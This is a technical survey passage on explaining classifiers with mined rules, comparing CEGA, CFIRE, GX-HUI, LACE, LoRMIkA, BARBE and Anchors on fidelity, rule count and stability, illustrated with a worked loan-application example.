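Neural networks have no paths to read, but a local explainer works on any classifier. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on rows similar to the one in question. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the prediction among the features. Anchors returns a short rule under which the prediction nearly always stays the same when the other features change. Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, mine the output of any of these with a method called CEGA:

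1. Compute a local explanation for each row of a development set, which the model did not see in training.
2. Turn the explanations into itemsets. An Anchors rule becomes one itemset with its conditions and the predicted class. LIME and SHAP give each feature a score, so CEGA makes two itemsets per row, one for each class. Each holds the features that count towards its class, apart from those with very small scores.
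3. Run Apriori on the itemsets.
4. Keep the rules that lead from a class to conditions, and drop a rule if a shorter one made from some of its conditions has a higher confidence.

Using two itemsets per row, one for each class, helps with rare classes because both classes get the same number of transactions, even if the model rarely predicts one of them.

Step 4 reverses the direction of the rules. All the rules so far had the form "conditions, so class". Alkhatib and colleagues call these discriminative rules, because they separate one class from the others. CEGA's rules have the form "class, so conditions". The paper calls these characteristic rules, because they describe what members of a class have in common. A discriminative rule has the ordinary confidence, n(X, c) / n(X), while the confidence of a characteristic rule is n(X, c) / n(c), which is the same as class support. In the loan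 table, "rent and short job, so refuse" has a confidence of 1.0, but "refuse, so rent and short job" has a confidence of 0.6.

Mining whole rows for characteristic rules would work badly, because any feature that all applicants share, such as the euro as currency, would get a confidence of 1.0. A table of explanations includes that feature only where the explainer gives it some weight, so characteristic rules mined from explanations are usable.

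The reversal also affects step 4. Adding a condition to a characteristic rule can never raise its confidence, for the same reason that it can never raise support. Step 4 therefore keeps a longer rule only if its conditions always appear together in the explanations for that class, and removes nearly all the others. The 11 sample rules that Alkhatib and colleagues print for the German credit data each have a single condition. Removing longer rules keeps the list short but can hide combinations. Suppose a model refuses low-income renters and low-income applicants with short jobs. CEGA would list low income, renting and a short job separately under "refuse", and a reader could not tell that a renter with a high income would not be refused for renting.

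Two of CEGA's sample rules are "bad credit, so purpose = education", with a confidence of 0.993, and "bad credit, so purpose = new car", with 0.987. Each applicant borrows for one purpose, so these can't both be shares of the applicants with bad credit. Both are high because, when there are two classes, CEGA adds a value to one class's itemset if the value's absence counts towards the other class. The figures fit a development set of 150 rows, with the education item in 149 of the 150 itemsets for "bad". The education rule therefore means that borrowing for education counts, or would count, towards bad credit in nearly every explanation, not that nearly all applicants with bad credit are borrowing for education.

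### Seven rules against 378

Alkhatib and colleagues tested CEGA on 20 two-class datasets. They explained XGBoost models, mined rules from the development rows, and scored the rules on separate test rows. They compared CEGA with the unmerged Anchors rules and with GLocalX, which merges local rules into fewer, more general ones. Their main score was AUC, the chance that the rules rank a random row from one predicted class above a random row from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results on the Adult income data follow.

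| Method | Rules | AUC | Agreement with the model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 378 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| CEGA, using Anchors | 7 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| GLocalX, using Anchors | 23 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.3 |

Across 20 datasets, CEGA needed 3 to 20 rules, while Anchors needed 9 to 842. Alkhatib and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between CEGA and Anchors, and both did significantly better than GLocalX. They tested only AUC for significance. Fidelity, the share of rows where the rules agree with the model, was higher for Anchors on 13 datasets, higher for CEGA on five, and tied on two. CEGA's much shorter lists therefore come with some loss of fidelity, usually a few points, although on the Mushroom data CEGA reached only 0.88 against 0.99 for Anchors.

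A rule such as "refuse, so low income" doesn't predict the outcome for a new applicant, so Alkhatib and colleagues add a naive Bayes classifier. It estimates how often each rule's conditions hold in each class, treats the rules as independent evidence, and combines these probabilities with how common each class is. The list of seven rules doesn't include these probabilities, so a reader could not reproduce the predictions from it alone.

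Alkhatib and colleagues also modified CEGA to produce discriminative rules, using SHAP as the local explainer for both versions. On the Adult dataset, 177 discriminative rules had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for seven characteristic rules. Across all the datasets, the characteristic rules had significantly higher AUC and were far fewer.

They conclude that the direction of the rules has a significant effect, but the minimum confidence also differed between the two directions. They tuned it on the development data for the characteristic rules and fixed it at 100% for the discriminative ones. At 100%, no rule can have a higher confidence than another, so step 4 removes nothing. Part of the difference between 177 rules and seven therefore arises because step 4 filters only the characteristic rules. Dropping longer rules with equal confidence, as Li's test does, would make the comparison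 fairer.

### CFIRE: features first, ranges later

CEGA cuts each continuous feature into five ranges of equal width, which brings back the problem of choosing cut points before mining. Müller and colleagues avoid it in CFIRE by mining the names of features without their values. The ranges come afterwards. For each class, CFIRE goes through five steps:

1. Collect the rows that the model assigns to the class.
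2. Run a local explainer on each of these rows. Divide each feature's score by the sum of all the scores, ignoring signs, and call the feature important if its share exceeds 1%. Each row's important features become a transaction.
3. Mine the closed frequent itemsets, with a minimum support of 1% of the class's rows.
4. For each itemset, take the rows in which all its features were important and find the smallest box that contains them, meaning the range from the lowest to the highest value of each feature. If rows of other classes also fall into the box, grow a small decision tree that divides it into smaller and purer boxes. Each box becomes a candidate rule.
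5. Choose rules greedily. Take the rule that covers the most rows of the class, then the one that covers the most of the remaining rows, and so on until the rules cover them all.

In the loan table, the refused applicants earn 18, 21, 24, 27 and 29 thousand. Suppose the explainer marks income as important in all five refusals, and housing as important for the four renters. The transactions are then {income, housing} four times and {income} once. The closed itemsets are {income}, with a count of 5, and {income, housing}, with a count of 4. The box for {income} runs from 18 to 29 and contains no approved applicant. The box for {income, housing} contains the renters who earn 18 to 27. In step 5, the income box covers all five refusals, so CFIRE stops with a single rule, "if income is from 18 to 29, refuse".

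No one had to choose a cut point, and the very high income of 120, which ruined the equal-width ranges earlier, has no effect on this box. However, an applicant who earns 15 meets no rule, although the model would surely refuse them too. Müller and colleagues defend closed ranges because they question whether a rule learned from data should imply that the model behaves the same way beyond that data, as Anchors rules such as "income below 30" do.

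Closed itemsets suit this input better than they suit whole rows, because closing an itemset now adds only features that the explainer marked as important. Müller and colleagues want the longer itemsets because each feature in an itemset limits the box, and a box with few limits covers too much.

The effect of the cutoff in step 2 depends on the number of features. With four features, the average share is 25%, so a cutoff of 1% removes only features with almost no influence. With the 57 features of the spam dataset that Müller and colleagues used, the average share is 1.75%, and the same cutoff can remove many. The minimum support of 1% is also low for small classes. If the model assigns 100 rows or fewer to a class, 1% of them is at most one row, so a set of features that mattered for only one row counts as frequent.

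Steps 4 and 5 don't guarantee the shortest possible list. Müller and colleagues show that finding the smallest rules that fit all the model's predictions exactly is NP-complete, so an exact search is infeasible in general.

### Seven hundred neural networks

Müller and colleagues trained 50 small neural networks on each of 14 datasets, seven with two classes and seven with more. They mined rules from about 10% of each dataset and tested them on another part. For each network, they ran CFIRE with three local explainers and kept the version that agreed best with the network on the rows used for mining. The explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP scores for any model) and Integrated Gradients, which adds up how a network's output responds as the input moves from a baseline to the actual row.

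They compared CFIRE with two versions of Anchors. The first could keep only as many rules as CFIRE had found. CFIRE had a higher average F1 than this version on 13 of the 14 datasets, although on five of these the difference was small compared with the spread between networks. The second version had no limit on the number of rules and beat CFIRE on eight datasets. On HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit, CFIRE reached an F1 of 0.86 with 14 rules, while Anchors without a limit reached 0.89 with 68. On Abalone, a dataset about shellfish, CFIRE used more rules than Anchors without a limit, about 25 compared with about 12.

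Limiting the number of Anchors rules makes the comparison fair in length but favors CFIRE, which determines its own number of rules. The unlimited version of Anchors better shows how much fidelity is lost by keeping the lists short, which on HELOC is three points of F1.

CFIRE mines each class separately, so a row can meet rules for two classes. In a sample from the blood-donation data, one rule predicts "no donation" for people who have given between 250 and 4,250 millilitres in total. Another predicts "donation" for those who have given between 1,250 and 8,500 millilitres and last gave one to four months ago. Someone who has given 2,000 millilitres and last gave within that period meets both. CFIRE then predicts with the rule that was more accurate on the mining rows, but the reader still has two opposite explanations.

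Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, found that 79% of HELOC test rows met rules for both classes when KernelSHAP was the explainer. The F1 was still 0.87, so a rule list can have a good fidelity score even when most rows meet conflicting rules.

The proposed remedy is to count how often each rule decides a prediction and remove the rules with the lowest counts first, stopping before accuracy on the mining rows falls by more than 5%. This shortened the lists by 31% to 45% on average, depending on the explainer, and reduced the share of rows with conflicting rules by about a third to a half. F1 on the test rows hardly changed. Removing only the rules that never decided a prediction shortened the KernelSHAP lists by 16%. On AutoUniv, however, 30% to 50% of rows still matched rules for different classes after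 pruning.

### Two scores for one method

CEGA and CFIRE both have results for a dataset of blood donors, where the task is to predict whether a person gave blood during a certain period. Alkhatib and colleagues report an F1 of 0.86 for CEGA with four rules, while Müller and colleagues report 0.09 for CEGA. Müller and colleagues also found that CEGA did not produce better-than-chance rules for both classes for any of their 50 networks.

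| | Alkhatib and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models explained | XGBoost | 50 small neural networks |
| Local explainer | Anchors | KernelSHAP, LIME or Integrated Gradients |
| Limit on rule length | none mentioned | three conditions |
| From rules to predictions | naive Bayes | not stated |
| F1 of CEGA | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The difference in models probably explains little of the gap. CFIRE described the same networks well on this dataset, with an average F1 between 0.90 and 0.92 whichever explainer it used, so the explanations contained enough information to reproduce the networks' answers. Switching from Anchors to the other explainers doesn't account for the gap either, since Alkhatib and colleagues still got 0.83 with SHAP and 0.72 with LIME.

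Müller and colleagues attribute CEGA's weak results in general to the limit of three conditions per rule, because short rules leave most features unrestricted. This is a weak explanation for the blood data, which has only four features. Three is also the default in CEGA's published code, so the original results may well have been produced with the same limit. CEGA's filter removes most characteristic rules with more than one condition, whatever the limit.

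That leaves the step from rules to predictions, which I think is the most likely cause. In Müller and colleagues' example, CEGA has one rule for each class. "No donation" goes with a first donation about 15 to 42 months ago, and "donation" goes with roughly five to nine donations in total. Someone with three donations who first gave five years ago meets neither rule. Naive Bayes would still predict a class, because not meeting a rule is also evidence, but a procedure that looks for a matching rule would find none. Characteristic rules are especially unsuited to this kind of matching, because most members of a class can have a property without most people with that property belonging to the class.

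An F1 of 0.09 is also lower than guessing would usually achieve with two classes, so a fault in how the rules were applied seems more likely than rules that are slightly too general. Running CEGA with naive Bayes on the same 50 networks would resolve this. Until someone does, neither score is a good estimate of how well CEGA describes a neural network.

### Keeping the scores as weights

CFIRE's cutoff treats a feature with 2% of the total score the same as one with 60%. Napolitano and Cagliero (2023), in *GX-HUI*, keep the scores by mining high-utility itemsets, a variant of frequent itemsets in which items have weights. An item's weight in a row is its Shapley value there, and the utility of an itemset is the sum of its items' weights over all the rows that contain it. Suppose low income has a Shapley value of 0.4 in each of the five loan refusals and renting has 0.2 in four of them. The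 utility of {low} is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, and that of {low, rent} is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the pair ranks higher although it covers fewer people. Because utility can rise when an item is added, the usual pruning does not work, and they use a specialised algorithm instead. They tested the method on four datasets, including Monks, an artificial dataset in which a row is positive if features a1 and a2 are equal or if a5 is 1. Among the 20 itemsets with the highest utility for the positive class, 80% contained a5 and 15% contained a4, which has no effect on the class. Among the top 1,000, 63% contained a4, more than the 57% that contained a1. The paper's advice to use 1,000 itemsets for tables with thousands of rows therefore seems risky. Napolitano and Cagliero compare their lists with ordinary Shapley values but do not measure fidelity.

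### When local explainers disagree

All these methods except the tree-based ones depend on a local explainer, and different explainers often give different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between the feature rankings of widely used methods was below 0.5. It argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. For example, they may compare a row with different baselines or change the other features in different ways. Such disagreement doesn't show that any of the methods is faulty, but an analyst who mines the explanations still has to choose one.

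The choice of attribution method affects the mined rules. The following figures for CFIRE, before pruning, come from Müller, Schneider and colleagues. Each cell gives the averages with KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, in that order.

| Dataset | F1 | Rules | Rows that meet rules for different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.87, 0.87, 0.85 | 23, 8, 11 | 79%, 30%, 29% |
| Blood donors | 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 | 4, 4, 2 | 13%, 22%, 3% |
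| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.74, 0.86, 0.74 | 2, 4, 5 | 88%, 32%, 15% |
| Wine | 0.66, 0.70, 0.39 | 4, 5, 5 | 7%, 2%, 10% |

On 11 of the 14 datasets, the three F1 scores lie within 0.07 of one another. The choice of explainer therefore has fairly little effect on fidelity, but it does affect the explanations. On HELOC, KernelSHAP and LIME lead to the same F1, but one rule list is almost three times as long as the other and its rules conflict with each other far more often. CFIRE chooses an explainer by how well the rules agree with the network on the mining rows, which can hardly distinguish between two such lists.

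The choice of explainer affects fidelity most clearly on Wine, which has 13 features and only 36 mining rows. The F1 there is 0.31 lower with Integrated Gradients than with LIME. CEGA's results also vary with the explainer. On a chess dataset, its AUC was 0.68 with SHAP, 0.91 with Anchors and 0.96 with LIME, while on a dataset of faulty steel plates SHAP was best at 1.00 and Anchors worst at 0.82. Over all 20 datasets, Anchors and SHAP led to higher fidelity than LIME on average, but no explainer was a safe choice for every dataset.

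Discretisation can change the reasons even when the explainer stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a classifier fixed and cut one feature, age, into ranges. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of rows, depending on the ranges and other settings. But 45% to 94% of rows kept the same class and had a large change in their KernelSHAP scores. The score for age changed by more than KernelSHAP's random variation in all six settings.

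LIME's score for age changed by more than its random variation in only two of the six settings, but this doesn't show that LIME is more reliable, because its scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the same explanation was repeated. An analyst who mines LIME explanations would therefore benefit from running the explainer several times and comparing the rules from each run. Cutting the features into ranges only after computing the explanations, as CFIRE does, avoids the changes caused by discretisation.

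## How can mined rules explain a single decision?

CEGA and CFIRE combine the explanations of many predictions into rules for a whole class. Someone whose loan application failed wants to know why the model refused that one application. An analyst could mine the whole table once and keep the rules that match the row, as Greco and colleagues do. But a rule that holds for the whole table may fail among applicants who resemble this one, and a pattern that matters only for a small group may never reach the minimum support. Several methods therefore mine only rows near the case, using the same basic recipe:

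1. Gather rows that resemble the case, or generate them.
2. Have the model assign a class to each of them.
3. Mine rules that end in a class.
4. Keep the rules whose conditions the case satisfies.

In the loan table, applicant 5 has a low income, an owned home and a short job, and the model refuses the loan. The closest rows are applicants 1, 2, 3 and 9, who each differ from applicant 5 in one feature. Among these five people, "low income, so refuse" has a confidence of 1.0, "short job, so refuse" has 0.8 and "own home, so refuse" has 0.5. The 0.8 for a short job is uninformative because all five have short jobs, so it is just the base rate of refusal among them. This is a drawback of looking only at close neighbours, since the more alike they are, the fewer features vary enough for the miner to compare.

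### Real neighbours or artificial ones

The number of real neighbours is limited. The loan table contains only six of the eight possible combinations of income, housing and job length. Nobody in it has either a low income, an owned home and a long job, or a high income, a rented home and a short job.

Suppose model A refuses everyone with a low income, while model B refuses anyone with at least two of three disadvantages: a low income, a rented home or a short job. Both models give the ten answers in the table, so rules mined from those rows can't distinguish them. The models disagree on both combinations missing from the table, so one artificial row with either combination would show which model is in use.

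Artificial rows can be generated in any number, but they may combine values that never occur together, such as being 19 and retired. The training data contains no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary, and the miner gives them the same weight as any others. Pastor (2021), in *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI*, therefore prefers neighbours from the training data. Motallebi, Anik and Zaïane, in *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using BARBE*, object that the analyst may not have the training data, and that it may be sparse near the case.

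### Four methods

| Method | Rows it mines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| PALEX (2019) | artificial rows, generated with the help of frequent patterns in the training data | patterns much more common in one predicted class than in another |
| LACE (2019) | the nearest real rows | rules of an associative classifier |
| LoRMIkA (2019) | the nearest real rows plus generated ones | the k best rules by a chosen measure |
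| BARBE (2023) | artificial rows | statistically significant rules |

PALEX uses FP-Growth to find frequent patterns in the training data, then uses them to guide how it generates new rows near the case, which should help keep together values that usually occur together. It then looks for contrast patterns, which are itemsets with a high growth ratio (class support in one class divided by class support in another). In the loan table, renting has a class support of 0.8 among refusals and 0.2 among approvals, so its growth ratio is 4. Motallebi and colleagues point out that the user has to set a minimum support and a minimum growth ratio, and that the model has to return probabilities as well as classes.

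LACE, by Pastor and Elena Baralis, takes the nearest rows in the training data, labels them with the model and trains an associative classifier on them. It keeps the rules that the case satisfies, except any rule that restates the whole row. To measure how much a rule matters, LACE replaces the values in its conditions with values drawn from the data and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It does the same for each single feature and for all the rules' conditions together. Mining the rules saves LACE from testing every subset of the features. LACE mines only real rows, but the replacement step creates artificial combinations of values.

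LACE also chooses the number of neighbours automatically. If its rules capture what matters to the prediction, replacing every feature in their conditions should change the probability about as much as replacing every feature in the instance. LACE adds neighbours until the two changes differ by less than 0.02, or until the difference grows. Across seven datasets and three classifiers, this reduced the difference by 48% on average, though on two artificial datasets it had almost no effect for most classifiers.

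Pastor illustrates LACE with Monks, an artificial dataset in which a row is positive if its first two features are equal or its fifth is 1. A neural network and a naive Bayes classifier both correctly classified a row that met both conditions. For the neural network, which had learned the pattern, LACE returned each condition as a separate rule. Replacing any one of the three values barely changed the network's prediction, because one condition still held, but replacing all three changed it drastically. For naive Bayes, which treats features as independent and can't learn that two of them are equal, LACE returned only the rule about the fifth feature.

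*LoRMIkA* (Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Buntine, 2019) mixes real and generated rows. It takes at least the 40 nearest training rows from each class, so the miner always has examples of both. Half of the generated rows lie between two of these neighbours x and y, at x + α(y − x) with α between 0 and 1. The method creates the other half by adding a scaled difference between two neighbours to a third, which can produce impossible values, such as 1 + 0.75 × (0 − 4) = −2 prior offences for a defendant.

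LoRMIkA copies all of a generated row's categorical values from the parent closest to the case, so it never creates a new combination of categories and would not find the rows that distinguish models A and B. Its search needs no minimum support and finds the k rules with the highest confidence, lift, support, coverage or leverage. Leverage is a rule's support minus the support expected if its conditions and the class were unrelated.

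BARBE learns its rules entirely from artificial rows. To make them, it cuts numerical features into ranges, varies each feature separately around the case and converts the ranges back into numbers. It has the model classify the resulting rows, then runs SigDirect, a rule learner that uses Fisher's exact test of significance instead of minimum support and confidence. BARBE reports the rules that match the case and predict the same class as the model. It also ranks each feature by the total support of the reported rules that contain it.

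The significance test still needs a threshold. In an earlier thesis on BARBE, *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using Association Rules*, Motallebi Shabestari (2020) found that the usual limit of 0.05 let in too many rules and that 0.00000005 worked best. A much stricter limit makes sense for generated data, because the user decides how many rows to create, and with enough rows even a tiny association becomes significant.

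### Rules that would reverse the decision

A refused applicant may care more about what would have to change than about the reasons for the refusal. LoRMIkA looks for rules that show this by sorting the rules it finds by whether the case meets their conditions and whether they predict the model's answer. Rajapaksha and colleagues demonstrate this on a 27-year-old man in the COMPAS data who had four prior offences and a 65% probability of being high-risk, according to a random forest.

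| Conditions | Does he meet them? | Predicted risk | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aged 26 to 29.25, violent recidivist | yes | high | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| fewer than 5 prior offences | yes | medium or low | 0.546 | 2.31 |
| more than 6 prior offences | no | high | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| over 29, fewer than 4 prior offences | no | medium or low | 0.87 | 3.7 |

Dividing confidence by lift shows that the forest rated about 76% of his neighbours high-risk. The rule about having fewer than five offences more than doubles the chance of a lower rating, from 24% to 55%, but a search by confidence alone would probably have missed it because it has the lowest confidence of the four. Rajapaksha and colleagues use such cases to argue that the most predictive rules are not always the best explanations.

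The last rule in the table would reverse the decision, but he can't act on it, because nobody can reduce their number of prior offences. Rajapaksha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that he is close to a tipping point, and that his predicted risk would fall if he did not reoffend for about two years. The rule doesn't support this, because it requires fewer than four offences and he would still have four.

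Even a rule that someone could act on may not change the model's decision, because it describes other people and not the effect of a change. In the loan table, "own home and long job, so approve" has a confidence of 1.0, based on applicants 7, 8 and 10. Suppose applicant 1, who has a low income, buys a home and stays in the same job for years. Model B would then approve the application, but model A would still refuse it. The rule doesn't show this because all three applicants it is based on also had high incomes. The analyst should therefore make the suggested change to the row and run the model again. Motallebi Shabestari proposed a more direct method, searching the artificial rows that the model has already labelled differently from the case for the closest one, but left the implementation for later.

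### Anchors: one rule, found by sampling

Anchors, from 2018, is the best-known method that explains a single prediction with a rule, and it doesn't mine patterns. It searches for a rule A such that

P(f(x′) = f(x) | A(x′) = 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x is the case, f is the model, x′ is a random variation of the case, and A(x′) = 1 means that x′ meets the rule's conditions. This probability is the rule's precision, and the usual target for it is 95%. Anchors adds conditions until sampling shows that the rule has reached the target, and prefers the candidate that covers the most rows.

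The precision of an anchor can differ greatly from the confidence of a mined rule. Suppose we test "rent, so refuse" for applicant 1 on model A. The rule's confidence in the table is 0.8, because most renters there have low incomes. Anchors would keep "rent" fixed and redraw the other features from the table, where half the incomes are low. The model would refuse only half of these rows, so the precision would be 0.5. The search would then try "low income", which has a precision of 1.0.

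A rule with a precision target also avoids a weakness of LIME's linear models. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME matched the model better than its rivals on average over the neighbourhood of a case, but did worse on the rows that share the feature values it had singled out, which are the rows a reader would apply the explanation to. Mined rules share this advantage with Anchors because a rule's confidence is calculated on exactly the rows that meet its conditions.

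However, Anchors returns only one rule. On the Monks row, it gave only the condition on the fifth feature, which is correct but leaves out the other reason. When no short rule is precise enough, the rule can become very long. For the man in the COMPAS example, it had ten conditions, one for almost every feature in his record. Speeding up the search can lengthen rules further. *MAnchors* (2025), which reuses rules from earlier cases, explained a language model's sentiment judgements with rules averaging 5.4 conditions, compared with 4.3 for ordinary Anchors.

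Rajapaksha and colleagues compared LoRMIkA with Anchors and LORE, which fits a decision tree to generated neighbours and extracts one rule for the decision and several for reversing it. LoRMIkA had the highest coverage in 18 of 19 combinations of dataset and model, partly because it could use a different rule for each measure. For one model on COMPAS, its rules had an average coverage of 0.65, a confidence of 0.99 and a lift of 4.11. A rule that covers 65% of rows at that confidence can't have a lift above about 1.55, so the coverage and the lift apparently come from different rules. The stability result is more convincing. In ten runs per case, LoRMIkA always used the same features, while the features Anchors used had an average overlap between runs of 0.63 to 0.85, where 1 means identical.

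More recent evaluations have also found Anchors unstable. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran the original Anchors experiments on three tabular datasets with four kinds of model each. In all 12 cases, some anchors for different classes could apply to the same row. These conflicts were least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression. Some conflict is to be expected with a 95% precision target, because each rule may be wrong on 5% of the rows it covers, and those may be the rows it shares with a rule for another class.

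*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) measured the robustness of Anchors and LORE on boosted-tree models. Robustness is high when similar rows get similar explanations. On six datasets, Anchors scored between 0.03 and 0.22 and LORE between 0.04 and 0.22, while decision trees trained to imitate the model scored between 0.11 and 0.96. The trees have an advantage because neighbouring rows often end up in the same leaf, while Anchors and LORE start a new search for each row. BARBE and the other methods that mine a new neighbourhood for each case could have the same problem.

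### BARBE's test on a decision tree

To check an explanation, researchers need to know which features the model actually used. Motallebi and colleagues therefore used a decision tree with a maximum depth of five in place of the black box. They took the features tested on a row's path through the tree as the true explanation. Their 11 datasets had 9 to 33 features, and the paths tested 2.9 to 4.9 of them on average. They explained up to 100 rows per dataset, generating 5,000 artificial rows around each for LIME and BARBE.

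The main score, F0.5, combines precision, which here is the share of named features that are on the path, with recall, the share of the path's features that the explainer names:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

One score favours precision. If the path has four features, naming two of them and nothing else scores 0.83, while naming all four plus four wrong ones scores 0.56. The other score, rank-biased overlap, runs from 0 to 1 and compares the order of the named features with the true order, giving more weight to the top of the list.

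| Dataset | F0.5: BARBE | F0.5: LIME | F0.5: Anchors | Order: BARBE | Order: LIME | Order: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Vowel | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Glass | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Breast | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Magic | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Wine | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
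| WPBC | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Poker | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Hungarian | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| WDBC | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Hepatitis | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.662 | 0.559 | 0.515 | 0.455 | 0.476 | 0.406 |

BARBE has the best F0.5 on eight datasets, although the paper's text puts it ahead on all but two. An explainer that always named every feature would average roughly 0.34, so all three methods find real information. LIME orders the features slightly better than BARBE on average, but only because of the Hungarian dataset. Without it, BARBE would lead by 0.458 to 0.446, so the test doesn't show that either method is better at ordering.

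The set-up favours BARBE in two ways. BARBE gives no explanation when its own rules predict a different class from the tree, and its averages leave out those rows. LIME's averages leave out rows by a looser criterion, while Anchors is scored on every row. The thesis also describes tuning BARBE's settings on the training rows of nine of the 11 datasets. Tuning alone doesn't explain BARBE's lead, though, because it also had the best F0.5 on the other two, WPBC and WDBC.

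### What a shallow tree leaves unshown

A decision tree is easy to explain with rules, since each of its paths is a list of conditions. Pastor measured how quickly this gets harder as the tree grows by explaining 100 predictions on COMPAS for trees of different depths. The table shows how often the rules included one with exactly the features on the path the tree followed.

| Maximum depth | LACE | Anchors |
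|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 60% | 42% |
| 4 | 30% | 13% |
| 5 | 26% | 8% |
| 6 | 16% | 9% |

Most of the other rules contained only some of the path's features (at depth 6, 75% of the cases for LACE and 90% for Anchors). Such a rule isn't necessarily wrong, because a path may include a check that doesn't affect the answer. If a tree refuses everyone with a low income but still checks their housing afterwards, "low income" is a complete explanation, although the evaluation would count it as partial.

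In the same experiment, LACE's scores for single features identified the path's features perfectly at every depth, but this result doesn't test the rule mining. Changing a feature that isn't on the path can't affect a tree's prediction, so that feature always scores exactly zero. The scores would separate the features less clearly for a neural network, in which nearly every feature may have some small effect. A neural network or a random forest also has no single path, so there is no true list of features to compare the scores with.

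Results from shallow trees may not carry over to deeper ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors with less than perfect precision are informative about trees of limited depth but uninformative about trees of unlimited depth. A deep enough tree can predict differently in a tiny region around any applicant, with almost no effect on the precision of a rule that covers thousands of others. The theorem allows for every possible tree, including very strange ones, so an anchor with 95% precision may still be a good guide to an ordinary model, but you can't tell from the anchor alone whether the model is ordinary.

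In one of two experiments that went beyond shallow trees, Pastor planted patterns in a random forest by relabelling every training row that matched a chosen combination of two or three values. Across 20 such combinations, LACE returned exactly the planted one in 86% of explanations and Anchors in 77%. Both methods can therefore find a simple rule inside a large model, but the planted rules were in a form that suits both methods.

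Motallebi and colleagues used BARBE to explain a neural network with two hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits. In 100 cases, they changed BARBE's highest-ranked features by one to two standard deviations, and the network's accuracy fell steadily as the changes grew. But large changes to almost any features could lower accuracy, so the result would be more convincing if they had also changed the lowest-ranked features.

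## How closely do the rules match the model, and how many arise by chance?

Analysts usually cite fidelity, the share of rows on which the rules and the model agree, as evidence that a list of mined rules describes a classifier. The score depends on how they turn the rules into predictions and which rows they use to compare them with the model's. A long list will also contain some rules that hold only by chance in the table being mined.

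### Turning rules into predictions

Several rules in a list may fit the same row and disagree about its class. Take three rules from the loan table. "Low income, so refuse" has a confidence of 1.0, while "own home, so approve" and "long job, so approve" each have 0.8. Applicants 4 and 5 both meet the first rule and one of the other two, and the model refuses both. Analysts settle such conflicts in several ways:

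- First match: the analyst puts the rules in order, and the first one that fits decides.
- Most accurate rule: the fitting rule with the highest confidence decides.
- Vote: every fitting rule counts for its class, either equally or in proportion to its confidence.
- Naive Bayes: every rule counts as evidence, whether or not the row meets it, as in CEGA.

| Method | Agreement on the ten applicants | Answer for low income, own home, long job |
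|---|---|---|
| First match, most confident rule first | 10 | refuse |
| First match, approval rules first | 8 | approve |
| Most accurate rule | 10 | refuse |
| Equal votes, with ties going to "approve" | 8 | approve |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 10 | approve |
| Naive Bayes, adding 1 to every count | 10 | approve |

The last column describes an applicant who is not in the loan table. Two approval rules outvote the refusal rule by 1.6 to 1.0, and naive Bayes favours approval by only 25 to 24. Models A and B fit the loan table equally well, but model A, which uses only income, would refuse this applicant, and model B would approve. The same three rules can therefore seem to describe either model. CEGA's two very different scores on the blood-donor data probably have a similar cause.

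The analyst can also turn each rule into a yes-or-no column and train a simple classifier on those columns, which gives each rule a weight. *Rule-Mining based classification* (Luck, Pallet and Damon, 2017) did this with rules mined from the true classes. On records of 303 heart patients, logistic regression used a median of 1,029 association rules and reached an average F1 of 84.1. A version that can set weights to zero used 11 rules, few enough to check by hand, and reached 81.4, though its score varied more between splits of the data.

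### Scoring on new rows

A list with one rule for every complete row matches the mined table perfectly but gives no information about other rows. The analyst should therefore mine on some rows, choose rules on others, and compute fidelity on a third set, as Verma and Gupta did.

Maszczyk, Kozielski and Sikora (2022), in *Rule-based approximation of black-box classifiers for tabular data*, measured how much the choice of rows matters. They trained a neural network, a random forest, a support vector machine and XGBoost on 29 public datasets, replaced the true classes with each model's predictions, and learned rules from the result. Their program builds rules with a covering algorithm instead of FP-Growth, and they tried three quality measures for comparing candidate rules. Correlation leads to broad rules, Precision (another name for confidence) to very specific ones, and C2 to rules in between.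 The table averages their results over the four kinds of model.

| Quality measure | Rules | Agreement on rows used for learning | Agreement on new rows | Balanced agreement on new rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 20 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| C2 | 35 | 96.6% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| Precision | 77 | 98.4% | 90.9% | 89.2% |

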